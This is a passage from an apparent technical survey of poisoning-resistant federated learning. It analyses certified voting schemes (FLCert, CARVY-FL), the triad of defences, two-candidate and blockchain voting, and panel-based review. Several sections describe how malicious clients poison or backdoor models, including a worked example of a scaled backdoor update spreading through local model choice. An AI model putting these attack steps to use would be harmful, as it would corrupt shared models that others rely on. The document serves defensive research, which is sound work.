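The main FLCert-D result is a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, using 500 groups and IID data. This means the correct digit led by at least 200 votes on 81% of the test images, although the average group had only about 120 training images. With moderately non-IID data, certified accuracy fell to 74%. Cao and colleagues repeated the non-IID experiment 50 times with different seeds for the hash and for training, and the results varied little.

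Hashing makes the groups uneven. If 1,000 clients fall at random into 500 groups, about 68 groups end up empty, and a group with no clients has no data to train its model. The FLCert-D implementation in *CARVY-FL* avoids empty groups by assigning one client to each group before it hashes the rest.

### What two-class clients do to a label vote

Weak models can produce an accurate vote if they make different mistakes. When Levine and Feizi split MNIST into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each, the average classifier was right on 49.5% of test images and the vote was right on 93.4%. Non-IID data make the models' mistakes less independent, because every model trained without a class will misclassify images of it.

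Experiments without attackers show how severe this can be. In *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), clients trained a shared model further on their own skewed data. Accuracy rose on the classes they held most of but fell to almost zero on those they lacked. *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten clients a single CIFAR-10 class and tested 15 existing methods. None exceeded 12.7% accuracy, and random guessing would give 10%. Those methods combine model parameters or predictions rather than counting votes, but a label vote also depends on models that recognise the input's class.

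The experiments in *CARVY-FL* use 100 clients, 20 for each of five data types. Clients of the first type hold only the digits 0 and 1, those of the second only 2 and 3, and so on. A random group of five clients has a 31.9% chance of containing nobody with a given digit. This is the clean-subset probability for k = 5 from earlier, with the 20 clients who hold the digit in place of 20 malicious ones. Only about 4% of random groups of five contain all five types.

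On average, then, about 14 of 20 random groups have a client with pictures of a 3. If those 14 models recognise a 3 and the other six all mistake it for the same digit, the margin is 8 and the prediction can withstand at most four malicious clients. The margin is larger if the six wrong votes are spread over several digits. In both cases 3 wins easily when there is no attack, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem. The result also depends on the hash, since an unlucky grouping may put most of the clients with a given digit in the same few groups.

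Grouping similar clients together makes training easier but the vote worse. With 20 groups and five client types, only four groups would be trained on the digit 2. The four groups trained only on 0 and 1 might all label a 2 as 1, giving a 4–4 tie, which goes to 1. *CARVY-FL* tested this arrangement using the clients' true types, so clustering errors did not affect the result. On MNIST with 50 training images per client, the vote classified only 26.7% of test images correctly, even without an attack.

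Another remedy is to add an "unknown" class for inputs that a model does not recognise. Ye and colleagues did this with the help of a shared set of unlabelled images and reached 67.3% accuracy in their one-class experiment. In the example with 14 informed groups, perfect use of the "unknown" class would raise the margin to 14. Giving every group a client that has examples of the digit could raise it to 20.

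### How CARVY-FL mixes data types

CARVY-FL aims to put every type in every group, although the server does not know which classes each client holds.

1. The server sends all clients the same initial model. Each client trains it for one epoch, meaning one pass through its data, and returns the update.
2. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the updates differ most. It then runs X-means, a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters. Clients with the same classes tend to send similar updates, so the clusters should match the data types.
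3. The server shuffles each cluster and forms a group by taking one client from every cluster. It repeats this until no clients remain, skipping clusters that are empty. This procedure is anticlustering.
4. Each group trains a model with SCAFFOLD, a federated learning algorithm for non-IID data. In FedAvg, each client's training drifts towards its own classes. SCAFFOLD estimates how a client's direction differs from the group's average direction and corrects the client's training steps accordingly.
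5. The models vote, with the same tie-breaking rule as in FLCert-D.

If the server identifies the five types correctly, it forms 20 groups of five, and every group has data for all ten digits. The first step reduces privacy somewhat, because the server needs each client's individual update and so cannot use secure aggregation, and because the clusters reveal which clients hold similar data. In FLCert-D with FedAvg, the server needs only the sum of each group's updates.

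The number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster, which works well when all types are equally common, as in the experiments. But if 60 clients held only 0s and 1s and each of the other types had ten clients, the algorithm would form 60 groups, and 50 of them would contain a single client with only 0s and 1s. A picture of a 7 would then get at most ten correct votes out of 60.

Mixing also limits the share of malicious clients that the certificate can cover. If there are T data types and every group must contain all of them, each group needs at least T clients. There can be at most n/T groups, so the certificate covers at most about n/(2T) malicious clients. For five types, this is 10% of all clients. If each client held only one of ten classes, it would be 5%.

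### Certified accuracy of CARVY-FL

The researchers compared CARVY-FL with FLCert-D on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each client had 50, 100, 200 or 500 training images. The researchers ran ten trials per setting with different random seeds. All methods used SCAFFOLD, so the differences come from the grouping. FLCert-D had 20 groups, the number that gave it the best overall results in preliminary tests.

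These are the results for MNIST with 50 training images per client:

| | CARVY-FL | FLCert-D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Most malicious clients with certified accuracy above 80% | 5 | 2 |
| … above 60% | 9 | 3 |
| … above 40% | 9 | 4 |
| … above 20% | 9 | 5 |

The two methods are almost equally accurate without an attack, so the benefit of mixing is almost entirely in wider vote margins. To certify an image against nine malicious clients, at least 19 of the 20 models must label it correctly. CARVY-FL achieved this on more than 60% of the test images, with only about 250 training images per group. With only 20 votes, its certified accuracy collapses at ten malicious clients, and better models could not prevent this.

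CARVY-FL was also more consistent on MNIST. Its standard deviation across trials stayed within about one percentage point, while FLCert-D's reached around ten points at m = 4. *CARVY-FL* cites the FLCert paper for the claim that random groups give unstable results when clients hold entirely different classes. The FLCert paper's 50 repeated runs varied little, but they used milder skew and 500 groups, so *CARVY-FL*'s own trials are better evidence for the instability.

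A separate test varied the number of groups, with 500 training images per client. Each method's score was the area under its certified-accuracy curve. On MNIST with 20 groups, CARVY-FL scored 853 and FLCert-D 413, compared with about 960 for a perfect classifier. With 50 groups, CARVY-FL scored 220 and FLCert-D 245. Those groups had only two clients each, too few to include all five types, so mixing types helps only when the groups are large enough.

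On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert-D at similar certified accuracy, but its results varied more between trials. Its standard deviation reached 15.0 points with 50 training images per client and 13.3 with 500, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for FLCert-D. In one of the ten trials at each of these sizes, X-means put clients of different types into the same cluster, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. If the other nine trials had similar results, standard deviations this large imply that certified accuracy in the failed trial was 40 to 50 points lower at its worst. With 500 training images, even the failed trial had higher certified accuracy than FLCert-D at every number of malicious clients.

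*CARVY-FL* also reports that a single global model's certified accuracy drops to nearly zero with one malicious client, and presents this as confirmation that ordinary federated learning is highly vulnerable. However, as in the FLCert comparison, the metric makes this result unavoidable. A single model provides only one vote, so the margin is at most 1, but certifying a prediction against one malicious client requires a margin of at least 2. A single model trained with the median or Krum would also score zero.

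### Attack success rates

The researchers ran a backdoor attack with 500 training images per client. Each malicious client took 100 images from each of nine classes, added a 3 × 3 pixel trigger in the bottom-right corner and labelled them all as class 0, the remaining class. The client trained only on these images and scaled up its update to dominate its group's average. Against a single global model, one to three malicious clients were enough to achieve an attack success rate of nearly 100% on both data sets.

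The voting schemes held out much longer. The next table compares the mean attack success rate of CARVY-FL with that of FLCert-D.

| Malicious clients (of 100) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 15% lower | about 10% lower |
| 8 | about 50% lower | about 40% lower |
| 10–11 | higher in some cases | higher in some cases |

CARVY-FL was tested against a harder placement of malicious clients than FLCert-D. For CARVY-FL, the researchers spread them over as many groups as possible, so ten malicious clients controlled ten of the 20 groups. For FLCert-D, the hash assigned them to groups, and ten reached only 8.7 groups on average. This makes CARVY-FL's advantage with six and eight malicious clients more convincing.

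The different placement also helps explain the reversal at ten malicious clients. The attacker then controlled 10 of the 20 CARVY-FL models. That was enough because the attacker's label was 0, which wins every tie. A client cannot choose its group in FLCert-D but may be able to influence its group in CARVY-FL, so the different placement does not simply make the test unfair. Over the full range of malicious-client counts tested, the area above the attack-success curve was 11.1% larger for CARVY-FL on MNIST and 14.9% larger on Fashion-MNIST.

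### When malicious clients influence the grouping

The certificate assumes that groups without malicious clients stay the same under attack. Hashing guarantees this, but CARVY-FL's clustering does not. This objection follows from the proof, and the experiments in *CARVY-FL* do not test it.

The certified accuracy comes from runs in which all 100 clients were honest, so honest updates determined the groups. In a real attack, a malicious client can send any update in the first step. PCA and X-means process all the updates together, so one false update can change the number of clusters and which honest clients end up in the same group. Groups with no malicious member may then train different models and vote differently. One malicious client could therefore affect more than one vote, so the limit of 2m on the loss of margin no longer follows.

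The effect may be small. Suppose one malicious client sends an unusual update and X-means puts that client in its own cluster, while the other clusters remain correct. The server still forms 20 groups. One lacks a data type, one has the malicious client as an extra member, and the others are as well mixed as before, although their membership may have changed.

The damage would be much greater if false updates made X-means merge the honest types. If all honest clients fell into one cluster, almost every group would contain a single client trained on two digits. In the test that varied the number of groups, CARVY-FL's score on MNIST fell from 853 with 20 groups to 21 with 100. Whether a few malicious clients could cause such a merger is an open question, but X-means mixed up types in two Fashion-MNIST trials even with no attacker present.

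The CARVY-FL paper concedes part of this. It says that an adversary may manipulate its updates to influence which cluster it joins, which is a disadvantage compared with random grouping. It also points out that certified accuracy covers any placement of the malicious clients, so it does not reflect FLCert's advantage of stopping them from choosing their groups. Neither these points nor the backdoor tests, which spread the malicious clients over separate groups, address changes to the groups of honest clients.

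A weaker guarantee still holds once the groups are fixed, because m malicious clients can change at most m votes. If the deployed system's margin is greater than 2m, honest training in the same groups would have produced the same label. But the attack may have made the groups worse than they would otherwise have been. The reported certified accuracy is therefore a proved lower bound only if clients become malicious after the server has formed the groups, and it does not cover fake clients that join earlier.

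Levine and Feizi faced a similar problem in a variant of their method for attacks that change only labels. They sorted all the training images and assigned each one to a part by its position, so its part also depended on the other images. This was safe because the attacker could not alter the images. CARVY-FL would need an equally trustworthy basis for its groups, but the one-epoch updates come from the clients themselves.

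## Clients choose among group models, then the models vote: the triad of defences

In FLCert and CARVY-FL, an honest client grouped with a malicious one cannot leave the group. It keeps training a corrupted model, and its data do not help the vote. *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mazetto and Zarpelão, 2026) instead gives every client all the group models, and each client continues from the one that works best on its own data. The triad consists of grouping, this local choice and a label vote. Mazetto and Zarpelão first presented the scheme in a 2024 conference paper, and Mazetto (2025) tested it further in a master's thesis. All three works have the same title.

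### The algorithm

1. The server draws N groups of k clients at random. It does this once, before training, and never redraws them. A client may land in several groups.
2. The server sends one starting model to all clients. Each client trains it on its own data and sends the result back.
3. For each group, the server averages the models of the members. A client in two groups contributes the same model to both averages.
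4. The server sends all N group models to every client.
5. Each client tests them on validation data that it has set aside and adopts the model with the highest score.
6. The client trains the adopted model and sends the result to the server, which repeats step 3 with the original groups. Training took 10 rounds on MNIST and 20 on the activity data (HAR).
7. After the last round, the server builds the group models once more and sends them to all clients. To label an input, a client runs all N models and takes the most frequent label, choosing at random if there is a tie.

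The experiments in the 2026 article used between 9 and 35 groups of three or five clients. Each client has a probability of k/n of being in any given group. With 50 clients and 15 groups of three, a client has about a 40% chance of belonging to no group at all. It still tests the models and predicts with them, but its own training never reaches the server's averages, so a malicious client outside every group can do no harm.

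Ghosh and Yin (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, also had clients choose among several models, but their purpose was to serve groups of users with different learning tasks. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each user belongs to and training one model per cluster. In the version described in *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), each client's update goes to the model the client chose. In the triad, the update goes to the client's original group, whichever model the client started from. Good models can therefore spread into poisoned groups, but bad models can also spread.

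### What local choice adds

If a group has two honest clients and one malicious client that sends a model with every parameter set to zero, the group's average is two-thirds of the honest clients' average. If the group trains alone, the honest clients start the next round from this shrunken model, and the malicious client shrinks the average again. With local choice, the honest clients notice that another group's model scores better and start from that one instead.

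One good group model can thus give every honest client a sound starting point, and the server needs no trusted data to find it. This avoids the privacy concerns about server-held data described in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025). Mazetto and Zarpelão took the idea of testing on the clients' data from *BaFFLe* (2020), in which clients vote to accept or reject a single global model.

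Local choice, however, leaves the malicious client in its group, so its next update goes into the same average and the group's final model is still damaged. The label vote is meant to outvote such models.

### Experiments on digits and activities

For MNIST, Mazetto and Zarpelão divided the images evenly among 30 or 50 clients. With 50 clients, each had 1,000 images for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. For HAR, they used 70% of each client's data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

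The thesis adds the subtle A Little Is Enough attack to the article's four:

- Label flipping: malicious clients relabel all their training data as 0, or as "walking" on HAR.
- Same value: they send a model with every parameter set to zero.
- Gaussian noise: they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter.
- Gradient scaling: they multiply each element of their gradients by a random number between 0.5 and 1.

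Gradient scaling is a mild attack. It shrinks an update but leaves the sign of every element unchanged, so it mostly slows training down.

The results are F1-scores, computed as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The researchers pooled these counts over all clients (micro-averaging). When every input has exactly one correct label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so the pooled score equals accuracy. A score of 0.8 then means 80% of test inputs received the right label.

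The researchers plotted scores for malicious shares of up to 90%. These are the main MNIST results that they state in figures, with undefended FedAvg as the baseline:

| Attack | Triad | Undefended FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | above 0.8 at 90% malicious | below 0.8 beyond 20% |
| Same value | above 0.8 at 90% | below 0.8 beyond 20% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.9 at up to 70% | about 0.6 at 10% |
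| Gradient scaling | above 0.9 at 90% | above 0.8 at up to 50% |

On HAR, the same-value attack did more damage. The triad scored above 0.8 with up to 50% malicious clients and above 0.7 with 90%, while undefended FedAvg scored above 0.8 only with 10%. Under gradient scaling, the triad still scored above 0.8 with 90% malicious clients. It matched the undefended scores with roughly 20% to 33% more malicious clients under label flipping, and with 20% to 55% more under Gaussian noise. In the thesis, Mazetto reports a score above 0.95 against the A Little Is Enough attack with 60% malicious clients.

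Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also did worse than the triad, though only marginally under two of the article's four attacks. Under the other two, label flipping and same value, they kept a score of 0.8 on MNIST only up to a malicious share of 20%. That is well below the near-half share that these rules can tolerate in theory. The article does not give the rules' settings, which matter because a trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values at each end has no protection beyond 20%.

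The number of groups made little difference, except on HAR under Gaussian noise, so Mazetto and Zarpelão recommend the smallest number tested. Group size hardly mattered on MNIST, but groups of three did better than groups of five on HAR. The 2024 version found almost no effect of group size on either data set, and reported HAR scores above 0.8 with two-thirds of the clients malicious. The article mentions no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance.

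### Removing one defence at a time

The researchers also tested two variants of the scheme, each with one part removed. Without the vote, each client predicts with the group model that scores best on its validation data. Without local choice, each client continues from its own group's model, or from a randomly chosen one if it has several groups. The full triad did better than both variants under every attack on MNIST and HAR.

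The variant without local choice resembles FLCert but is weaker. A client in two groups trains from one group's model and contributes the result to both, so poison can still pass between groups through shared members. In FLCert-P, such a client would train a separate model for each group. The test therefore shows that local choice helps within this design, but not whether the triad resists these attacks better than FLCert.

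Combining the models' predictions did not help when Mazetto applied the scheme to regression, using air-quality readings divided among ten clients. Numerical predictions rarely coincide, so each client averaged the models' outputs instead of taking a vote, giving more weight to models with a lower validation error. Under most attacks, grouping and local choice worked better without this averaging, probably because a corrupted model can shift an average a long way, whereas it counts only once in a vote on labels.

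### The results at 90% malicious

The scores at 90% are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The next table shows the expected make-up of 15 groups of three clients drawn from 50.

| Malicious clients (of 50) | Groups with no malicious client | Groups with only malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 (20%) | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 25 (50%) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 35 (70%) | 0.3 | 5.0 |
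| 45 (90%) | 0.0 | 10.9 |

The results are plausible up to a malicious share of about 70%. Few groups are free of malicious clients, but most have at least one honest member, and these attacks may leave a mixed group's model usable. For instance, averaging a good model with zeros shrinks all its parameters by the same factor, and this does not necessarily change which label scores highest.

When 90% of clients are malicious, about 11 of the 15 groups have only malicious members. Under the same-value attack, these groups' models consist entirely of zeros and give every image the same label. Their 11 identical votes outnumber the other four, so the score should be about 0.1, yet the reported score is above 0.8. Label flipping raises the same problem, because a group that trains only on images labelled 0 learns to label every image 0. A lucky draw could explain the result for one configuration,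 but the researchers report it for 15, 25 and 35 groups.

Step 7 is one possible explanation. If clients send the model they have just chosen, without further training or tampering, each final group model is an average of models that clients judged best. Malicious clients in the main experiments poison their updates but still choose honestly, so they would help spread the best model. The article does not say whether the attack continues in this step.

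A separate test on MNIST, with 50 clients and 25 groups of three, fits this explanation. In this test, malicious clients adopted the model with the lowest score instead of the highest. The triad did better than undefended FedAvg throughout, but its score held steady only until about half of the clients were malicious and then dropped sharply. An attacker who controls a client has no reason to let it choose honestly, so 50% malicious clients is a better guide to the scheme's robustness on MNIST than 90%.

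### Communication, privacy and local data

In each round, every client downloads every group model. With 50 clients and 15 groups, that is 750 downloads, compared with 50 for FedAvg if all clients take part. With the 1,000 clients and 500 groups of FLCert's MNIST experiments, it would be 500,000. In FLCert-D, a client downloads only its own group's model during training. Clients in the triad's defences must also test all N models in every round and store them for prediction. Mazetto acknowledges that no one has formally measured this overhead.

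Clients also have less privacy in small groups. If two malicious clients know they share a group of three, they can subtract their own contributions from the group's model and recover the third client's model exactly.

Letting clients choose among group models works only if each client's validation data resemble the task. HAR has 10,299 examples from 30 people, which leaves each client about 34 for validation. That is enough to reject a model of zeros, but the measured accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate can easily be off by five percentage points.

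Skewed data, which *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes as a feature of real deployments, cause a more serious problem. A client with only pictures of 0 would give a perfect score to a model that always answers 0, which is what the label-flipping attack produces. Neither experiment tests this case, because the MNIST clients all had similar data and the HAR volunteers all performed the same six activities. Mazetto warns that clients may also make the reverse error and discard an honest group's model because the group had poor or unusual data.

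### Why the separate-group certificate fails

The certificate for separate groups relies on each malicious client changing at most one vote. Local choice removes that limit, even if the groups share no members.

Suppose nine clients form three separate groups, A, B and C, and one client in A is malicious. Without an attack, all three groups' models label a certain picture 7. The picture contains a small pattern of pixels that the attacker wants to use as a trigger for the label 0. The vote margin is 3, so the prediction is safe against one malicious client if each group trains alone.

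With local choice, the attack can proceed as follows.

1. The attacker trains a very good digit model on public data and adds a backdoor, so that it labels any image with the trigger 0. The malicious client scales its update so that A's average becomes this model.
2. All clients test the three models. A's model scores 0.97 on ordinary digits, while B's and C's score 0.93. Every honest client adopts A's model.
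3. The clients in B and C train the adopted model and send the results to their own groups. Both groups' models now contain the backdoor.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups train alone | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 wins, 2–1 |
| Local choice, after round 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 wins, 2–1 |
| Local choice, after round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 wins, 3–0 |

Honest training may weaken the backdoor, but the malicious client can plant it again in every round. Local choice makes this attack easier, because honest clients carry the poisoned model into the other groups.

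Even a clumsy attack invalidates Cao and colleagues' proof, which requires a group with no malicious clients to train exactly the same model as it would have without the attack. If A's model would have been the best without the attack, B's clients would have adopted it. Once the attacker ruins it, they adopt C's instead, so B ends up with a different model and perhaps a different vote. In the triad, the proof's requirement holds only for the first round. After that, any client's update can influence every group's starting point, so one malicious client might change all N votes. A certificate against that client would require a margin above 2N, but the margin can't exceed N. The certificate for overlapping subsets fails for the same reason.

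Mazetto and Zarpelão argue on theoretical grounds that the scheme withstands dishonest choices as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, since a majority vote tolerates a dishonest minority. But the models, not the clients, vote at prediction time, and with 24 malicious clients out of 50, only about 13% of the possible groups of three contain no malicious client, even before the clients' local choices mix the groups.

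The published evidence for the triad is therefore empirical. It covers five untargeted attacks and one form of dishonest choice, and Mazetto leaves backdoors to future work. None of the tests includes a malicious client that tries to get honest clients to choose its group's model.

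## Client votes between two options

In the schemes in this section, clients vote between candidate models, and all of them train the winner in the next round. In the triad, by contrast, each client keeps the model it prefers, so several models stay in use at once. The candidates here come from applying aggregation rules to the updates of everyone who trained in that round, rather than from random subsets of clients. One malicious client can therefore influence every candidate, so counting the subsets without malicious clients cannot prove robustness. The vote is still useful because clients can test each candidate on their own examples, which a server without data cannot do.

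### Two candidates from two aggregation rules

In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, Yi, You and colleagues (2023) start with two attacks. Malicious clients can place their updates outside the range of the honest ones (a siege attack) or among them (a sneak attack). A rule that corrects for one attack makes the other worse, and the server cannot always tell from the updates which attack it faces.

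The two-phase method 2PRASHB computes two averages. Suppose there are n clients and the server allows for up to f malicious ones, where f is less than half of n. For the inner average, the server finds the tightest cluster of n − f updates and averages them. For the outer average, it finds the tightest cluster of f updates, discards it and averages the rest.

For example, three honest clients send −2, −1 and 3 for some parameter, so the honest average is 0. Two malicious clients join them, and f is 2.

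| Attack | Malicious updates | Plain average | Inner average | Outer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneak | 2 and 2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Siege | 10 and 13 | 4.6 | 0 | 8.7 |

In both cases one of the two averages is exactly right and the other is worse than doing nothing. A vote settles which to use:

1. The server builds one candidate model from each average and sends both to all clients.
2. Each honest client draws a fresh batch of its own data, computes the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of both models and votes for the lower one. Malicious clients vote as they like.
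3. The model with more votes becomes the next global model.

The clients can choose the better candidate but cannot reject both. An attacker might bias both averages at once by placing some updates far from the honest ones and others in a cluster among them.

Yi and colleagues prove guarantees only for the inner average and leave a guarantee for the full method, including the vote, to future work. In one version, with f malicious clients out of n, the inner average's distance from the honest average is at most (2√2 + 1)·f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest updates. With seven malicious clients out of 35, that factor is 0.96, so the bound allows an error almost as large as the largest distance itself.

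### Why the server stops at two

With more than two candidates, honest clients can split their votes. Suppose 55 of 100 clients are honest and the server proposes two good models and a bad one. If the honest clients divide 28 to 27 between the good models and the 45 malicious clients all choose the bad one, the bad model wins even though most clients voted for a good one. Yi and colleagues forbid a third candidate for this reason.

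With one good and one bad candidate, the same 55 honest clients outvote the 45 malicious ones if they all agree. They still win if four of them vote for the wrong model, but a fifth wrong vote produces a tie. When honest clients split evenly because the two models are about equally good, the malicious clients decide the election but gain little. A split is more dangerous with non-IID data, because honest clients may divide when each model performs poorly on different classes, and the attacker can then choose which classes the winning model gets wrong.

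The problem arises because each client has only one vote. If clients could approve as many models as they wanted, each good model could get 55 approvals and the bad one 45. LiD-FL's list of models also avoids the problem.

### How the two-phase vote performed

The main experiments had 35 clients and used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. Malicious clients attacked through their updates and voted for the candidate with the higher loss. The table compares centred clipping with the version of 2PRASHB that measures clusters by squared distances. Centred clipping limits the length of each update and had the best worst-case accuracy among six existing rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Each figure is the lowest accuracy under any attack tested, averaged over five runs.

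| Malicious clients (of 35) | 2PRASHB, IID data | Clipping, IID data | 2PRASHB, non-IID data | Clipping, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 60% | 82% | 43% |
| 7 | 75% | 49% | 72% | 25% |
| 14 | 61% | 20% | 35% | 12% |

The voting method loses little accuracy on IID data until the share of malicious clients reaches 40%. On strongly non-IID data, it becomes unreliable at that share. Its accuracy there was 35% under an attack that reverses the sign of updates, with a standard deviation of 22 points across runs. Plain averaging was more accurate than voting under some other attacks in the same setting, for instance 57% against 43% under label flipping.

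The researchers also compared 2PRASHB with the inner average alone, on IID data with seven malicious clients. Both had about the same accuracy under four of the six attacks. Under the omniscient attack, in which malicious clients use the honest updates to compute a large push in the wrong direction, the inner average alone reached 1% accuracy and 2PRASHB reached 79%. But 2PRASHB adds both the outer average and the vote, and the comparison does not include a variant that always uses the outer average, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the vote.

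The choice of attacks also favours the outer average. In four of the seven attacks on FEMNIST, including the omniscient one, all malicious clients send the same update. Identical updates form the tightest possible cluster, so the outer rule removes exactly those updates if f equals the number of malicious clients. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this for one of the four attacks. Malicious clients that spread their updates out would be harder to remove.

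### Accepting or rejecting one model

In the other kind of election, voters compare a single candidate with what they had before. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Each round has four steps.

1. The system draws some clients at random as proposers. They train the current model, and the blockchain averages their results with FedAvg.
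2. A random panel of other clients downloads the average, and each voter scores it on private verification data.
3. A voter accepts if the new score is at least (1 − ε) times the score from the previous round. The tolerance ε was 0.05 in the experiments, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 passes and a fall to 0.85 does not.
4. If more voters accept than reject, the average becomes the new global model. Otherwise the system discards it.

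Proposers and voters must also stake tokens. Proposers lose their stake if the panel rejects the model, and voters in the minority lose theirs to the majority. A client without enough tokens for a stake has to leave permanently.

The experiments had 50 clients. In each round, five proposed and the other 45 voted. The tasks were predicting loan defaults and identifying ten diseases in chest X-rays from clients with non-IID data. The X-ray task was scored by the area under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5.

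| Malicious share | Loans, FedAvg | Loans, with vote | X-rays, FedAvg | X-rays, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.975 | – | 0.695 | – |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

These scores come from tests in which malicious clients sent harmful updates but voted honestly. They measure how well an honest panel handles malicious proposers, so the 40% is not comparable with the 40% in the 2PRASHB tests. With 20 malicious clients and 45 voters, at least 25 voters are always honest. If the other 20 lied, as few as three mistakes by honest voters could reverse the result.

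Dong and colleagues justify the honest votes with a theorem that rational malicious clients gain nothing by lying. They calculate that a false vote loses about 0.31 of a stake on average. The calculation treats every malicious share of the panel from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If malicious clients are a minority, this overstates how often liars win. The more doubtful assumption is that attackers care more about tokens than about damaging the model. Someone paid to ruin a model may accept losing stakes. In a separate simulation with only honest proposers, malicious voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, but they could cast false votes until then.

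The penalties also fall on honest clients, because every proposer in a rejected round loses a stake. In the X-ray experiment, clients started with 64 tokens and the stake was 32, so losing two stakes could be enough to exclude an honest hospital.

### Panels that look for backdoors

Voters who check only an overall score will usually accept a model with a backdoor. *BaFFLe*, an early accept-or-reject scheme, addresses this by having voters check each class separately. In each round, ten randomly chosen clients receive the new model and the last 21 accepted ones. Each voter calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject if the latest change is an outlier. If at least q voters reject, the server returns to the previous model. The voters need only the combined model, so the scheme works with secure aggregation, unlike 2PRASHB, whose server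 has to see individual updates.

In the main tests, with one attacking client and q = 5, the ten voters caught every backdoor on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. They wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the history held 11 earlier models instead of 21, the voters missed every attack on FEMNIST.

The quorum q must exceed the number of malicious voters, or they could block every honest model, but it cannot exceed the number of honest voters who notice an attack. When the attacker tuned the backdoor to look normal on its own data, up to five of ten voters missed it. From this, *BaFFLe* derives a limit of 3.3 malicious voters in ten, or three in practice.

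Even three lying voters leave almost no room for choosing the quorum q. If about half of the seven honest voters miss the attack, three or four would notice it, so q would have to be exactly four, and the defence would fail whenever only three noticed. The paper recommends a q between five and seven, based on tests without coordinated false votes, but the rejections would never reach that quorum in this case.

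### The chance of a malicious panel

Like the clients drawn for training, a random panel can have a malicious majority even if most clients are honest. If s is the malicious share of a large population and the panel has v voters, an odd number, the probability is

P = Σ C(v, j) · s^j · (1 − s)^(v−j), summed over every j above v/2.

For nine voters and a 30% malicious share, adding the terms from j = 5 to j = 9 gives a 9.9% chance that malicious clients form the majority. Larger panels are safer, but how much safer depends on the malicious share.

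| Voters | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious | At least once in 100 rounds, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 16.3% | 31.7% | almost certain |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.9% | 26.7% | almost certain |
| 21 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 17.4% | 93% |
| 45 | 0.0003% | 0.2% | 8.6% | 22% |
| 99 | below 0.0001% | 0.002% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The last column uses 1 − (1 − P)^T, the chance that an event with probability P happens at least once in T independent rounds. *FedVal* (2023) applies the same formula to the clients chosen for training. At a 30% malicious share, a malicious majority occurs about once every ten rounds with nine voters and about once every 400 rounds with 45, so even with 45 voters one is still likely during a 1,000-round training run. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore sets the sample size so that, with a chosen probability, the number of malicious clients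 stays within the aggregation rule's limit in every round of the run.

In a small population the risk is lower, because each malicious client drawn leaves fewer malicious clients to draw. Nine voters drawn from 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, have a malicious majority 7.7% of the time. Mistakes by honest voters raise the risk. If each honest voter in the large population is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority among nine voters rises from 9.9% to 21%.

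In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) use panels of clients to rank individual updates by loss. The server then removes the updates that these reviewers most often rank among the worst. They state that with 20% malicious clients and at least ten reviewers, honest reviewers equal or outnumber malicious ones with probability above 99%. This is correct for one round, but most of their experiments drew ten reviewers from 100 clients in each of 100 rounds. Over those rounds, the chance that malicious reviewers outnumbered honest ones at least once was about one in three.

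Final accuracy in those experiments was only two to three points below that of FedAvg without an attack, even though malicious reviewers submitted false rankings. One bad panel probably does limited damage when the attack is untargeted and later rounds can repair it, but a backdoor needs only one accepted round to take effect.

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) claims that the chance of a malicious committee majority is noticeable only when more than half of all clients are malicious. This is true of very large committees but not of nine voters. The paper's committee consists of the best performers from the previous round, so malicious clients can behave well until they hold half the seats. The fallback is to restore an earlier model from the blockchain, which requires someone to notice the attack.

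Some experiments hide the risk by fixing the number of malicious clients in each round. *DROP* (2025) criticises an earlier defence, FLIP, for always selecting four malicious and six honest clients.

Letting every client vote removes the risk of a small panel. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client tests every update, and an update needs more than half of the votes. With 100 clients and 100 updates, that takes 10,000 tests per round, so other systems use a small panel and accept the risk. One is BlockDFL, which *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes as using a small, randomly selected committee.

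### Small losses that add up

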